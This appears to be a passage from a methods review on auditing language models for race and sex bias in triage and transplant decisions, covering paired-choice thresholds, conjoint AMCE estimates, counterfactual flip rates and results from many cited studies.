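*Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested three older models by having each choose one of 15 medically compatible candidates for a kidney. When the prompt left out blood type, height and weight, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose women and ethnic minorities more often than their share of the list. When the prompt included those details, the choices came closer to the groups' shares. Gemini 2.0 Pro showed the opposite pattern for ethnicity, favouring minorities when it had all the details. More medical information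 therefore does not reliably weaken a group effect. Comparing choices with each group's share is also a rough method, because it ignores differences between the candidates in waiting time and other grounds for priority.

### Worsening the favoured patient's prognosis step by step

A better experiment would start from a tie and gradually worsen the prospects of the patient the model favours. For example, two patients might need the last intensive-care bed, each with an 80% chance of survival and 20 further years of life if they survive. The researcher would then lower the favoured patient's chance to 79%, 75%, 70%, 60% and 40%, presenting the pair at each step in both orders and with the group labels swapped. The researcher would also present pairs from the same group with the same gaps in survival, to measure how strongly the model responds to survival when the label cannot affect its choice.

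The switching point is the quantity to look for. It is the survival gap at which the favoured patient's chance of getting the bed falls to 50%. In the paired-choice model without an interaction, it equals g divided by b, converted into points of survival. The next table gives the favoured patient's chance of getting the bed, assuming b = 0.8 and no position effect. For the two models with a preference, it uses the odds ratio of 8.07 that Gandhi and Balas found for Black patients.

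| Model | Equal survival | 5 points worse | 10 points worse | 20 points worse | 40 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 50% | 40% | 31% | 17% | 4% |
| Preference only at ties | 89% | 40% | 31% | 17% | 4% |
| Preference with a constant weight | 89% | 84% | 78% | 62% | 25% |

The two models with a preference have indistinguishable results in the first column but very different results in the second. The model with a constant weight has a switching point of about 26 points. At a gap of 20 points, it would cause about nine more deaths per 100 decisions than a model with no preference. The model that favours a group only at ties would cause no additional deaths, but its choices could still be unfair, especially in a hospital whose coarse scores produce many ties.

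The first steps have to be small, because a preference may give way after only a few points. Gibson and colleagues used an answer format that would suit this experiment. They told the models to give each patient a probability of priority instead of picking one, and added that the higher probability would count as the recommendation. This format would show a shift from 70% to 60%, which a forced choice could miss. The researcher would also need some forced choices to check that the stated probabilities match what the model does.

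Exact survival figures also leave less room for doubt than a general statement that two patients have the same prognosis. But Gui and Toubia found that stating a fact can make a model give it too much weight. If that happened with survival, b would be too high and the switching point too low, so the preference would seem easier to outweigh than it would be in an ordinary patient record.

The researcher could also offer a lottery at every step and record when the model stops using it. Suppose the model uses the lottery when the Black patient's chance of survival is five percentage points lower, but gives the Black patient the bed outright when the white patient's chance is five points lower. The patient who is slightly less likely to survive then gets a lottery only if that patient is Black. The model's outright choices still seem to follow survival alone, because it never directly chooses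 the patient with the worse chance.

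## Experiments that vary many patient attributes at once

Worsening one patient's prognosis step by step measures a single criterion against a single label. Patient descriptions contain many more details, and testing them this way would take a separate experiment for every combination. A conjoint experiment randomly varies all the details at once and estimates the effect of each from the same set of choices. Marketing researchers have used the method since the 1970s to find out what buyers value in a product. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) worked out which causal effect the method measures and brought it into political science.

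### From random patients to an average effect

A conjoint experiment on the last intensive-care bed could run as follows:

1. Choose the attributes and their values, such as an 80% or 50% chance of survival, an age of 35 or 70, dependents or none, and male or female.
2. Draw each value at random for each patient, so that women have the better chance of survival as often as men do.
3. Show the language model two such patients, make it choose one, and repeat with new patients in a fresh conversation each time.
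4. For each value, work out what share of the patients who had it got the bed, and compare the shares.

The difference between two shares estimates the average marginal component effect (AMCE). For a change from value t₀ to value t₁, the definition is

AMCE = Σ w(r) × [P(chosen | t₁, r) − P(chosen | t₀, r)], summed over all r

Here r is the rest of the question, meaning the patient's other attributes and the whole description of the rival patient, and w(r) is how often that combination occurs. Researchers can rarely calculate the sum term by term. In an experiment on presidential candidates, Hainmueller and colleagues had 186,624 possible candidates and collected ratings of only 3,466. But random assignment gives women and men the same mix of other attributes on average, so the simple difference between the share of women chosen and the share of men chosen is an unbiased estimate of the sum,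 whatever rule the model uses to choose.

The following results are invented. They come from 1,000 pairs, so 2,000 patients, with 1,000 patients at each value.

| Attribute | Got the bed with the first value | Got the bed with the second value | AMCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival: 80% or 50% | 700 | 300 | 40 points |
| Age: 35 or 70 | 560 | 440 | 12 points |
| Dependents: some or none | 530 | 470 | 6 points |
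| Sex: woman or man | 530 | 470 | 6 points |

All four effects are changes in the chance of getting the bed, so they are directly comparable. In this example, being a woman raises that chance as much as having dependents does, and half as much as being 35 instead of 70. Gandhi and Balas's audit used a similar design, but it did not vary the patients' prognosis.

The comparison holds only for the values in the experiment. If the researcher had used survival chances of 60% and 50%, the effect of survival would have been much smaller and sex would have looked more important. A claim that survival affects a model's decisions more than sex does therefore needs to include the survival gap that was tested.

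Hainmueller and colleagues also assume that earlier questions do not affect later answers and that the order of the two profiles does not matter. Starting a fresh conversation for each question ensures the first. The order often affects language models' answers, so a researcher has to randomise it and check whether the attributes' effects differ between positions.

### What the average leaves out

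An AMCE depends on which other attributes the researcher includes, even if the model's weights stay the same. If the model in the table follows the paired-choice equation, dropping survival from the descriptions raises the effect of sex from 6 points to about 9, because large survival gaps no longer decide many of the pairs. Two studies could therefore correctly report different effects of sex for the same model.

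It also depends on how often each combination occurs. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, found that 88% of the conjoint articles they reviewed in political science journals made every value of an attribute equally likely. They reanalysed an experiment in which 1,583 Americans each judged ten pairs of candidates. Among candidates for Congress, the original effect of being a woman was close to zero (−0.09 percentage points). But equal probabilities had produced many candidates unlike any real politician. When de la Cuesta and colleagues weighted the profiles to resemble actual members of Congress, being a woman hurt Republican candidates and helped Democratic ones.

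The same could happen in triage. A model might favour women among younger patients and men among older ones, and an experiment with equal numbers of younger and older patients could find no overall effect of sex. In a hospital where most patients are old, the model would favour men overall. Drawing age and chance of survival independently also creates unlikely patients, such as a 90-year-old with a better chance of survival than most 35-year-olds. The model may treat such a description as false or as a puzzle.

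Researchers can exclude impossible combinations of attributes, as Hainmueller and colleagues did in an experiment on immigration, where a doctor had to have at least two years of college. The remaining profiles may still be atypical, so De la Cuesta and colleagues recommend drawing profiles from real-world frequencies or reweighting the results afterwards. For triage, hospital records could supply the frequencies, but the group label and the criteria may be so closely linked in those records that few patients would help researchers separate their effects.

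A result near zero is therefore weak evidence of fairness. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) points out that a narrow confidence interval around zero shows only that the average effect is weak, although researchers often conclude that the attribute does not matter. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) uses a stricter standard for interactions, an equivalence test. Researchers must state in advance the largest effect they would call negligible, then show that the data rule out anything larger.

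An AMCE also doesn't show what most respondents prefer. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, proved that it can have the opposite sign from the majority's preference, because it gives strong preferences more weight than weak ones. For example, if three of five language models favour women by 4 points and the other two favour men by 16, the average favours men by 4 points.

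*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* defends the AMCE as a measure of how an attribute changes a candidate's expected share of the vote. The same argument applies well to a hospital that runs one model on thousands of patients and wants to know how many decisions a label would change, but not to claims about "language models" in general, because no hospital uses the average of five models.

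### The Moral Machine

The first conjoint studies of language models were about self-driving cars. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, people around the world decided whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes failed. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, generated 50,000 such scenarios and gave them all to GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, and 10,000 of them to GPT-4. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 favoured women over men more strongly than people did, while Llama 2 slightly favoured men.

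*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended this to 52 models. Among human respondents, the AMCE was about 0.1 in favour of women and 0.5 in favour of the young. The AMCE in favour of women was 0.4 for GPT-4 and about 0.7 for Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o matched people on sex, but its AMCE in favour of the young was only 0.2. Updates could change the result considerably. GPT-3.5's AMCE in favour of women fell from 0.5 in the March 2023 version to 0.2 in the January 2024 version.

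These figures are larger than the same preferences would produce in the bed experiment. When the Moral Machine tests sex, it puts women on one side and men on the other, so an AMCE of 0.4 means that the women survive in 70% of cases. If each patient's sex were drawn at random, half of the pairs would have two patients of the same sex, and the same preference would give an AMCE of only 0.2.

Takemoto left out every answer that did not clearly pick a side. That removed about 5% of the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 20% from the Llama 2 model in the results. A larger Llama 2 model gave almost no valid answers, so Takemoto dropped it. The published effects therefore cover only the dilemmas in which a model clearly picked a side. If a model declines mostly when only sex separates the two sides, the remaining answers provide little evidence about the cases where sex would be decisive. Studies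 should count refusals separately and break them down by attribute.

### How models weigh kidney patients

Kidney studies are closer to triage. Dickerson and colleagues gave nine models the same questions that people had answered in three earlier experiments. They used fixed scenarios instead of random profiles, and their main comparisons did not include race or sex. Their results describe how models weigh criteria against each other and how stable those weights are, which matters for any attempt to express a group label in terms of a criterion.

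In the first experiment, each model chose between the patients in 14 pairs, 60 times per pair. The patients in each pair differed in age, alcohol consumption before diagnosis, number of dependents, or some combination of these. The models mostly agreed with the human majority in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but they disagreed with one another about dependents. GPT-4o favoured the patient with more dependents when nothing else differed, but always chose an 18-year-old with none over a 32-year-old with two.

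Claude 3.5 Haiku's apparent preference for patients with fewer dependents may be an artefact. In all three pairs that differed only in dependents, the patient with fewer was listed first. When Dickerson and colleagues reversed the order of the patients, Claude's preferred patient changed in 36% of the 14 pairs, always where the number of dependents differed. With the randomness of its answers set to zero, Claude usually chose the patient with more dependents in two of the three pairs. The original answers alone could have led a researcher to report a prejudice against parents.

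In another experiment, the researchers created eight patients by combining three details: age 30 or 70, one drink a month or five a day, and healthy or with skin cancer in remission. Each of 289 people compared all 28 possible pairs, and each model compared all 28 pairs 30 times. Models and people agreed on the best two and the worst two patients. For the four patients in between, people tended to put age ahead of drinking, while many of the models did the reverse.

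Some models decided by a single attribute. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, however much that patient drank and whether or not they had had cancer. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People were more flexible and sometimes preferred an older patient to a young heavy drinker with a history of cancer.

AMCEs don't show this difference. Suppose a model compares patients by age first, considers drinking only if the ages are equal, and considers health only if both are equal. With random profiles, the AMCEs would be 50 points for age, 25 for drinking and 12.5 for health. Age would seem to count twice as much as drinking, but no advantage in drinking or health could outweigh a difference in age. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* warns against reading differences between AMCEs as rates at which respondents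 would give up one attribute for another.

If sex replaced drinking in that model, its 25-point effect would look alarming, even though sex would only break ties between patients of the same age. To detect this, a researcher has to look at the pairs in which the label and the criterion favor different patients, such as those where the woman has the lower chance of survival. A conjoint experiment already contains such pairs, so no extra data is needed.

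The models' priorities also depended on whether they could see their earlier answers, as they could in the main experiment. When Dickerson and colleagues asked each question in a fresh conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to always putting age first. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whoever was Patient A when a young heavy drinker competed with an old light drinker of the same health. Hainmueller and colleagues assume that earlier questions and the order of the profiles don't affect choices. Neither assumption held for these models, so a single set of "weights" for any of them would be misleading.

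The last comparison used cases that had divided people in earlier research. When one patient was better in every respect, the models agreed with the choice nearly all people made. In the disputed cases, the models gave more weight to the years a patient would gain and the hours they would work after the transplant, while people gave more weight to waiting time and obesity. Life-years have serious defenders as a criterion, but working hours are closer to the judgements of social worth that the Seattle dialysis committees made.

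### Coin flips and training on human choices

Each model's answers also varied far less than people's answers did. Across the 14 pairs, 17% of human answers went against the majority, while for each model the figure was between 0.2% and 6%. Some of this difference is expected, because the human answers came from many people and each model's answers came from a single model. But a hospital would use one model repeatedly, so a question that divides people would get the same answer nearly every time.

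Dickerson and colleagues then added the option of flipping a coin. People chose it at a fairly even rate across the scenarios, but the models hardly ever chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models did, though still well below the human rate. Replacing "flip a coin" with statements such as "both patients deserve the kidney", "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. Using fresh conversations had more effect in a few cases, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, which then always flipped a coin in two of the pairs that differed only in drinking.

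Hosseini and colleagues' models, by contrast, usually chose at random, but the patients in that study differed only in past behaviour, and most of the models were newer. Either difference could explain why the results differ, so the fact that some models rarely chose at random does not establish that language models cannot recognise a tie.

Training can make a model flip a coin more often, but mostly not in the cases where people do. The researchers trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from predicting 58% of new human choices to 77%, and from 45% to 66% when people could also flip a coin. But more than 60% of the trained models' coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models didn't flip in over three-quarters of the cases where the person had.

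### Real candidates for real kidneys

Murray and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, used records from the American transplant network instead of invented patients. They first tested whether three models could tell if a kidney suited a candidate. A kidney was suitable if the donor and candidate had compatible blood types, heights within 12.5 cm of each other and weights within 15 kg. Of the 25 pairs of kidneys and candidates, 10 met these criteria, so a model that always answered "no" would have been right 60% of the time.

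| Model | No rules given | Rules given | Rules and worked examples given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 80% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 88% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 72% | 84% | 85% |

Even when given the rules, the models got between 12% and 20% of the answers wrong. Claude never approved an unsuitable match but rejected half of the suitable ones. Gemini approved 96% of the suitable matches, but more than a quarter of all the matches it approved were unsuitable. Current models would probably do better at such simple arithmetic, but this kind of test should still come before any test of fairness, because a model that misapplies the size rule will make errors that vary with sex.

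The fairness tests used 20 kidneys, each with its own list of 15 suitable candidates. The models chose the best candidate in one task and ranked the whole list in another. They did both tasks with and without information on blood type, height and weight. In the ranking task, each candidate received a Borda score, from 14 for the top place to 0 for the bottom, so one point equals one place on the list and the average is 7.

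These are Claude's results for the four largest groups, which make up nearly all of the 300 candidates:

| Group | Share of candidates | First choices without medical details | First choices with them | Ranking score without them | Ranking score with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 41% | 16% | 40% | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Black | 30% | 36% | 38% | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Hispanic | 20% | 34% | 15% | 7.4 | 8.1 |
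| Asian | 8% | 14% | 7% | 8.4 | 6.0 |

Claude's lean on Hispanic candidates reversed between the two tasks. With all the details, it chose them first less often than their share of the list would predict, but on average ranked them higher than any other large group. Adding the medical details more than halved how often Claude chose them first, but raised their ranking. With all the details, Gemini chose women first 33% of the time, close to their 32% share of the list, yet ranked them nearly a full place above men. A check of first choices alone would have missed this difference, which matters because hospitals offer organs to candidates in order, so places further down the list also affect how long people wait.

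Murray and colleagues asked about each kidney 15 times per condition, so their results provide much less evidence than the same number of answers about different kidneys would. Claude chose Hispanic candidates first 44 times, 16 fewer than a proportional 60, and that gap is about the number of answers collected for one kidney. The shortfall for white candidates without medical details, 49 choices instead of 123, is about the number collected for five kidneys and is harder to attribute to chance.

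Claude and GPT-4o ranked women and Asian candidates higher when the medical details were missing, but the paper's averages show the reverse for Gemini, whose score for Asian candidates was 6.0 without the details and 8.3 with them. Murray and colleagues' conclusion that all three models ranked these groups higher without the details therefore also needs correcting.

Other details in the records, including age, the date each person joined the waiting list, home state and a score for expected survival after a transplant, could explain some of these leans. In one case that the researchers examined closely, all three models ranked two candidates who lived near the donor highest and the only two with blood type AB lowest. People with type AB can accept a kidney of any blood type, so they have more chances of another offer. Distance and blood type are both defensible grounds for ranking candidates.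 Type AB is more common among Asian Americans than among white Americans, so a model that ranked type AB candidates lower for this reason would rank Asian candidates lower on average without responding to their ethnicity. That could account for part of Claude's shift once blood type was visible, but not for Gemini's shift in the other direction.

### Implied weights and published ones

Transplant policy offers a comparison that intensive care mostly lacks, because some of its weights are public. In March 2023 the American transplant network began ranking lung candidates by a composite allocation score. At its introduction, the score's 100 points were divided as follows:

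| Ground | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Urgency, from expected survival without a transplant | 25 |
| Expected survival after the transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Being hard to match, through blood type, height or immune sensitivity | 15 |
| Ease of getting the lungs to the patient | 10 |
| Having donated an organ while alive | 5 |

The score gives no points for race, sex, dependents or income, but it can still favour one group on average. Short candidates get extra points because fewer donated lungs fit them, and more women than men are short. Tall women do not get these points, and the criterion is stated openly, so anyone can inspect and dispute it.

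The points cannot be compared directly with a model's AMCEs. Being under 18 earns up to 20 points, which is a large amount, but few lung candidates are children, so these points decide few real cases. In an experiment where half of the patients were children, being under 18 would have a very large AMCE.

A fairer comparison would apply the score to the same random pairs of patients that the language model sees. The researcher would record which patient in each pair the score ranks higher and calculate AMCEs from those choices too. If the experiment assigns sex independently of height and every other criterion, the true AMCE of sex under the published score is exactly zero, so a reliable effect of sex in the model's choices is a departure from the policy. The same test would reveal departures unrelated to group, such as giving post-transplant survival twice the influence it has under the score.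 Dickerson and colleagues used human choices as their standard, and Murray and colleagues used each group's share of the list, so neither study made this comparison.

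## Changing one detail in a realistic emergency case

Emergency nurses usually rate one patient at a time instead of choosing between two. Researchers test language models on this task with counterfactual pairs of triage notes, which differ only in a detail such as the patient's race, sex, insurance or housing. The model rates each note separately, so it can give both patients the same rating.

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) made 9,346 pairs of patient notes from the records of a Boston emergency department. One note describes Keisha, a 59-year-old woman with abdominal pain who is taking 46 breaths a minute. Its copy describes DeShawn, a 59-year-old man with the same complaint and vital signs. Young and Matthews invented the first names because the records contain none. Five models rated every patient on the Emergency Severity Index, from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

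### Flip rate and direction

A pair flips if the model gives its two versions different urgency levels, and the flip rate is the share of pairs that flip. Flips harm all patients when they are equally common in both directions, because any patient's place in the queue may depend on an irrelevant word, but they harm one group in particular when most go in the same direction. Suppose 100 pairs differ only in the patient's sex, and 20 of them flip. The woman might get the less urgent level in 10 of those 20 pairs, or in 18. The flip rate is 20% in both cases, but women wait longer than men only in the second.

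Combining the two measures gives the net share of pairs in which one sex loses out:

net share = f × (r − 1) / (r + 1)

Here f is the flip rate, and r is the number of flips where the woman is rated less urgent divided by the number where the man is. The net shares in this table follow from Young and Matthews' figures. A positive share means women are rated less urgent more often than men.

| Model | Flip rate | Ratio r | Net share | Flip rate without name, age and sex |
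|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | +4.4 points | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | +1.7 points | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | +0.5 points | 4.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 points | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 points | 63.5% |

Nemotron's decisions flip almost four times as often as DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's net effect on one sex is more than twice as large. The flips by GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral are statistically indistinguishable from an even split between the two directions.

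The last column suggests that much of the flipping has nothing to do with sex. Young and Matthews removed the line with the patient's name, age and sex and made the pronouns neutral. They present this as a way to reduce bias, but it also serves as a check on noise, because it makes Keisha's and DeShawn's notes identical. DeepSeek still gave the two copies different levels in 11.9% of pairs, so its original flip rate is not evidence that it responds to sex. The direction of its original flips is still evidence that it does, because noise should favour women and men about equally, as it did on the identical notes. Gemini almost never flipped on identical notes, so nearly all its original flips were responses to the details that were later removed. The check is imperfect because removing the patient's age may make some cases harder to rate.

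In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) decided in advance to attribute flip rates below 5% to chance. That limit is too low for some models. The paper cites an experiment by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which six models changed their answers to an unchanged prompt between 2.5% and 23.7% of the time. A model's flip rate therefore needs to be compared with how often the same model changes its answer on repeated, identical notes.

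The ratio can also be misleading. When DeepSeek was prompted to reason step by step, the net share of pairs in which the woman lost out roughly doubled, to 8.6 percentage points, even though the ratio improved from 2.15 to 1.35. The net share grew because the flip rate rose from 12.0% to 57.5%.

An overall figure also hides differences between complaints. For chest pain, DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10. A patient's sex can be clinically relevant, particularly when heart disease is possible. But doctors have also long taken women's heart attacks less seriously than men's, and a model may have learned that pattern from medical text.

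### Comparing groups with each other

Many researchers compare a labelled note with an unlabelled one. This mainly tests how the model reacts to extra text, though it can look like a test of bias. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) provide data that show the difference in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*. They added one line at a time to notes on 352 children's emergency visits, stating for example that the child was White or needed an interpreter. They then counted how often the rating differed from that of the unlabelled note.

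These are some of their results for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and for a version that they had trained further on triage cases:

| Model | Added detail | Any change | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further trained | White | 4.8% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Further trained | Black | 4.3% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Further trained | Speaks English | 6.3% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| Further trained | Needs an interpreter | 5.4% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
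| Original | Stable housing | 18.8% | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Original | Unstable housing or homeless | 18.2% | 2.6% | 15.6% |

Mentioning that a child is Black changes 4.3% of ratings, but mentioning that a child is White changes slightly more, so the figure for Black children alone does not show that the two groups are treated differently. Subtracting the children rated more urgent from those rated less urgent leaves a net 7 of 352 rated less urgent when labelled White and 3 when labelled Black. That is a difference of four children, or about 1 percentage point. The difference between children described as speaking English and those described as needing an interpreter is three children.

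For housing in the original model, the "any change" column leads to the opposite mistake, because it hides a difference in how the model treats the two groups. The two phrases changed almost the same share of ratings, but the changes for stable housing nearly always lowered a child's urgency, while those for homelessness usually raised it. The net gap between the groups is about 31 percentage points.

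The bare note still helps show whether a gap comes from one version of the note or both. In this case it came from both. The model apparently treated stable housing as reassuring, although most people would assume the patient had it if the note didn't mention housing.

Even subtracting the rates does not replace directly comparing each child's two labelled versions. The further-trained model changed 17 ratings when the label was White and 15 when it was Black. If these were largely the same children, as few as 4 of the 352 would get different levels depending on race, but if they were all different children, 32 would. The published rates are consistent with both, so the flip rate could be anywhere from about 1% to about 9%.

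### Details that should never matter and details that might

Some of the details that researchers change could be relevant to urgency. Aljohani and colleagues divide them into two kinds:

- Race, language, insurance, income and housing should not change the level, unless they affect how ill the patient is or how much of the patient's history is available.
- An ambulance crew's advance warning, a recent hospital stay or concern about safety at home may contain real information about urgency, so a clinician has to review any shift.

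Any shift in a model's urgency rating after one detail is changed counts as "counterfactual sensitivity", but only a shift with no clinical justification counts as "potential bias". When the note mentioned concerns about safety at home, the original model rated 33% of the children more urgent and 2% less urgent. A nurse might be reluctant to leave such a child in a waiting room with the adult who brought them. But the prompt had told the models to disregard safety at home, so the shifts were at least a failure to follow instructions.

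If a child's parents need an interpreter and none has arrived, the nurse knows less about the symptoms and may reasonably be cautious. A fairer test of language bias would state that the nurse had obtained a full history through an interpreter.

Aljohani and colleagues were more worried about crowding. When they added that the child had arrived during a busy night or weekend, the further-trained model rated 10.5% of the children less urgent and 2.8% more urgent. A busy department doesn't make a child less ill, and the Emergency Nurses Association warns nurses against lowering ratings for this reason. But when the added text described an ordinary weekday arrival, the model also rated 6.5% of the children less urgent and 0.9% more urgent. The net shift toward less urgent ratings differs by only about 2 points between the two arrival times, so most of the apparent effect of crowding is again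 a reaction to added text.

A model that ignored every added line would pass all these tests and still be useless, so the researchers also added findings that should raise urgency. The further-trained model rated every child more urgent when the note said the child was having a seizure, and 90% of the children more urgent when it described severe pain. Its small response to race was therefore not due to a general failure to use added information.

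### What the tests of race found

The best-known test of this kind comes from *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024). Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 emergency cases, and nine other models answered four questions about each: whether the case was urgent, which tests to order, where to treat the patient, and whether a mental health assessment was needed. Each case appeared once without a label and once with each of 23 labels for race, gender identity, income, housing or sexual orientation. The version in *Nature Medicine* expanded this to 1,000 cases and 32 patient backgrounds and produced more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025).

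The effects on triage were small. In the 2024 version, Black, Native American, homeless and transgender patients were 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more likely to be rated urgent than the same patients without a label. The largest differences were in mental health assessments, which the models recommended far more often for some groups, including homeless and transgender patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes the published patterns as consistent across all nine models, even after correcting for the number of comparisons.

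Omar and colleagues used the unlabelled case as their baseline. Some labels raised urgency significantly and others did not, which extra text alone cannot explain. But establishing a difference between Black and White patients requires comparing their results directly. A significant rise for Black patients and a non-significant one for White patients would not be enough, because the rise for White patients might have narrowly missed the threshold for significance.

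Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, made such comparisons and varied sex and race together. They gave each patient from a public sample of the Boston records 12 identities, combining two sexes with six races, and had seven models rate the resulting 2,280 cases. These are the average levels for Black and White patients in four of the models, where a lower number means more urgent:

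| Model | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.05 | 2.75 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.10 | 3.00 | 2.71 | 2.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.52 | 2.51 | 2.47 | 2.48 |
| o3-mini | 2.86 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.87 |

GPT-4o mini rated White women 0.3 of a level more urgent than White men, but rated Black women and Black men the same. A researcher who varied sex only among Black patients would have concluded that sex doesn't affect this model's ratings. The model's widest gap was two-thirds of a level, between White men and Native Hawaiian women. Neither sex nor race had a significant effect in o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

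In Lee and colleagues' averages, White men were the least favoured group in only three of the seven models, including a tie with Asian men in Claude 3 Sonnet. Lee and colleagues write that this was true of every model. GPT-4o gave its least urgent average rating to American Indian patients, and Gemini gave its to Black men.

The most consistent results on race come from *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026), which used 120 cases from the same Boston department and changed a single word in each, such as "a 47-year-old Black male" to "a 47-year-old White male". When five open models rated the cases on their own, between 6% and 11% of ratings flipped, and most flips gave the Black patient the more urgent rating. For Phi-4, which had the narrowest split, 63 flips rated the Black patient more urgent and 26 the White patient. For Llama 3.3, which had the widest, the counts were 99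 and 11.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether discussion would correct this. Five copies of a model rated the patient, saw some or all of the others' ratings, and revised their own over two rounds. A final model call then used the ratings to set the triage level. The researchers combined five models with four patterns of communication to make 20 kinds of team, and ran each three times. Black patients received more urgent ratings on average in 57 of the 60 runs, and there was no gap in the other three.

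Discussion can remove an individual copy's odd answer, but not a preference that all five copies share. In one case, three copies rated the Black version one level more urgent than the White version, and two rated both versions the same. After one round of discussion, those two switched to the majority's rating. Hiding the patient's race from the final call made little difference because the earlier ratings already reflected it.

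The 60 runs reuse the same 120 patients and the same five models, so they don't count as 60 independent pieces of evidence. They establish the direction of the gaps well for these models, but not for others. The gaps were small, between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level. A gap of 0.05 is equivalent to moving one patient in twenty up one level.

By contrast, a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* detected no effect of race or sex in 960 responses from ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for the public. An anchoring remark, which suggests in advance how serious the problem is, had a strong effect. This shows that the test could detect a large influence on urgency, but not that it could have detected one as small as 0.05 of a level. If half of the responses concerned each sex, an analysis that ignored the pairing of cases would have a margin of error of up to 6 percentage points for the difference between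 the sexes.

### Why the results differ

The effect of a patient's sex differs between studies, even those that use the same hospital's records. In Lee and colleagues' data, GPT-4o mini and two Claude 3 models rated women 0.1 to 0.3 of a level more urgent than men. In Young and Matthews' data, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Flash rated women less urgent. The two studies have no models in common, and Young and Matthews also changed the patient's name, which can itself affect the ratings.

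The results agree better when the models are similar. In Lee and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 70B rated Black patients 0.03 to 0.04 of a level more urgent than White patients of the same sex. In Wang and colleagues' test, Llama 3.3 70B, rating alone, had a gap of 0.05 to 0.06. This suggests that the choice of model explains a good part of the disagreement, and that a result for one model is weak evidence about a model from another developer.

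The choice of model can also matter far more than the patient's identity. In a study of pain treatment, Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations. None of 1,386 comparisons between patients of different race or sex remained significant after correction. But the share of responses that gave the same White male patient the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings.

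Instructions meant to prevent bias can also change the result, sometimes for the worse. When Young and Matthews told GPT-4.1 Nano not to let demographics influence its triage ratings, its flip rate rose from 9.9% to 38.1% and its ratio fell to 0.80, turning a nearly even split into a net lean of about 4 points against men. When Wang and colleagues warned every copy in a team about stereotypes, the gap in favour of Black patients grew in 17 of the 20 kinds of team. Both instructions mention demographic groups, which may draw the models' attention to them. Asking for step-by-step reasoning roughly doubled DeepSeek's net effect against women, but cut the widest gap in GPT-4o mini's ratings from 0.66 of a level to 0.23.

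The share of ratings that change with a patient's race depends on which cases are tested, even if the model's preference stays the same. Suppose a model judges urgency on a continuous scale, rounds to the nearest level, and places Black patients 0.05 of a level higher. If the cases are spread evenly along the scale, the race label changes 5% of ratings. It changes almost none if nearly all the cases are clear-cut, such as cardiac arrests and sprained ankles, and many if most are borderline. Young and Matthews balanced their sample across the five levels and eight types of complaint, so their flip rates would not directly apply to the mix of patients in an ordinary waiting room.

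The models Omar and colleagues tested could choose only between "urgent" and "non-urgent". A label that would move patients from level 4 to level 3 on a finer scale might not change that choice, which could help explain why the effects they found on triage were so small.

This also helps explain why forced choices, such as those in Gandhi and Balas's experiment, produced much larger effects of race. A slight preference can decide every tie, but it changes a rating only when the patient is close to the boundary between two ratings.

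## Whether the same criterion counts equally for every group

A language model can give the same accepted reason for all its decisions and still treat two groups differently. It may apply the reason more strictly to one group, for example by denying women the last bed more often than men with an equally poor chance of survival. Or it may infer the reason more readily for one group, for example by taking the same headache as a sign of a brain tumour in a man and of something milder in a woman. The interaction term, h, in the paired-choice equation represents unequal strictness.

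To detect whether a criterion counts more for one group than another, a researcher varies the criterion over several levels within each group and compares how much the decision changes with each step. Audits that change only a patient's sex can't do this.

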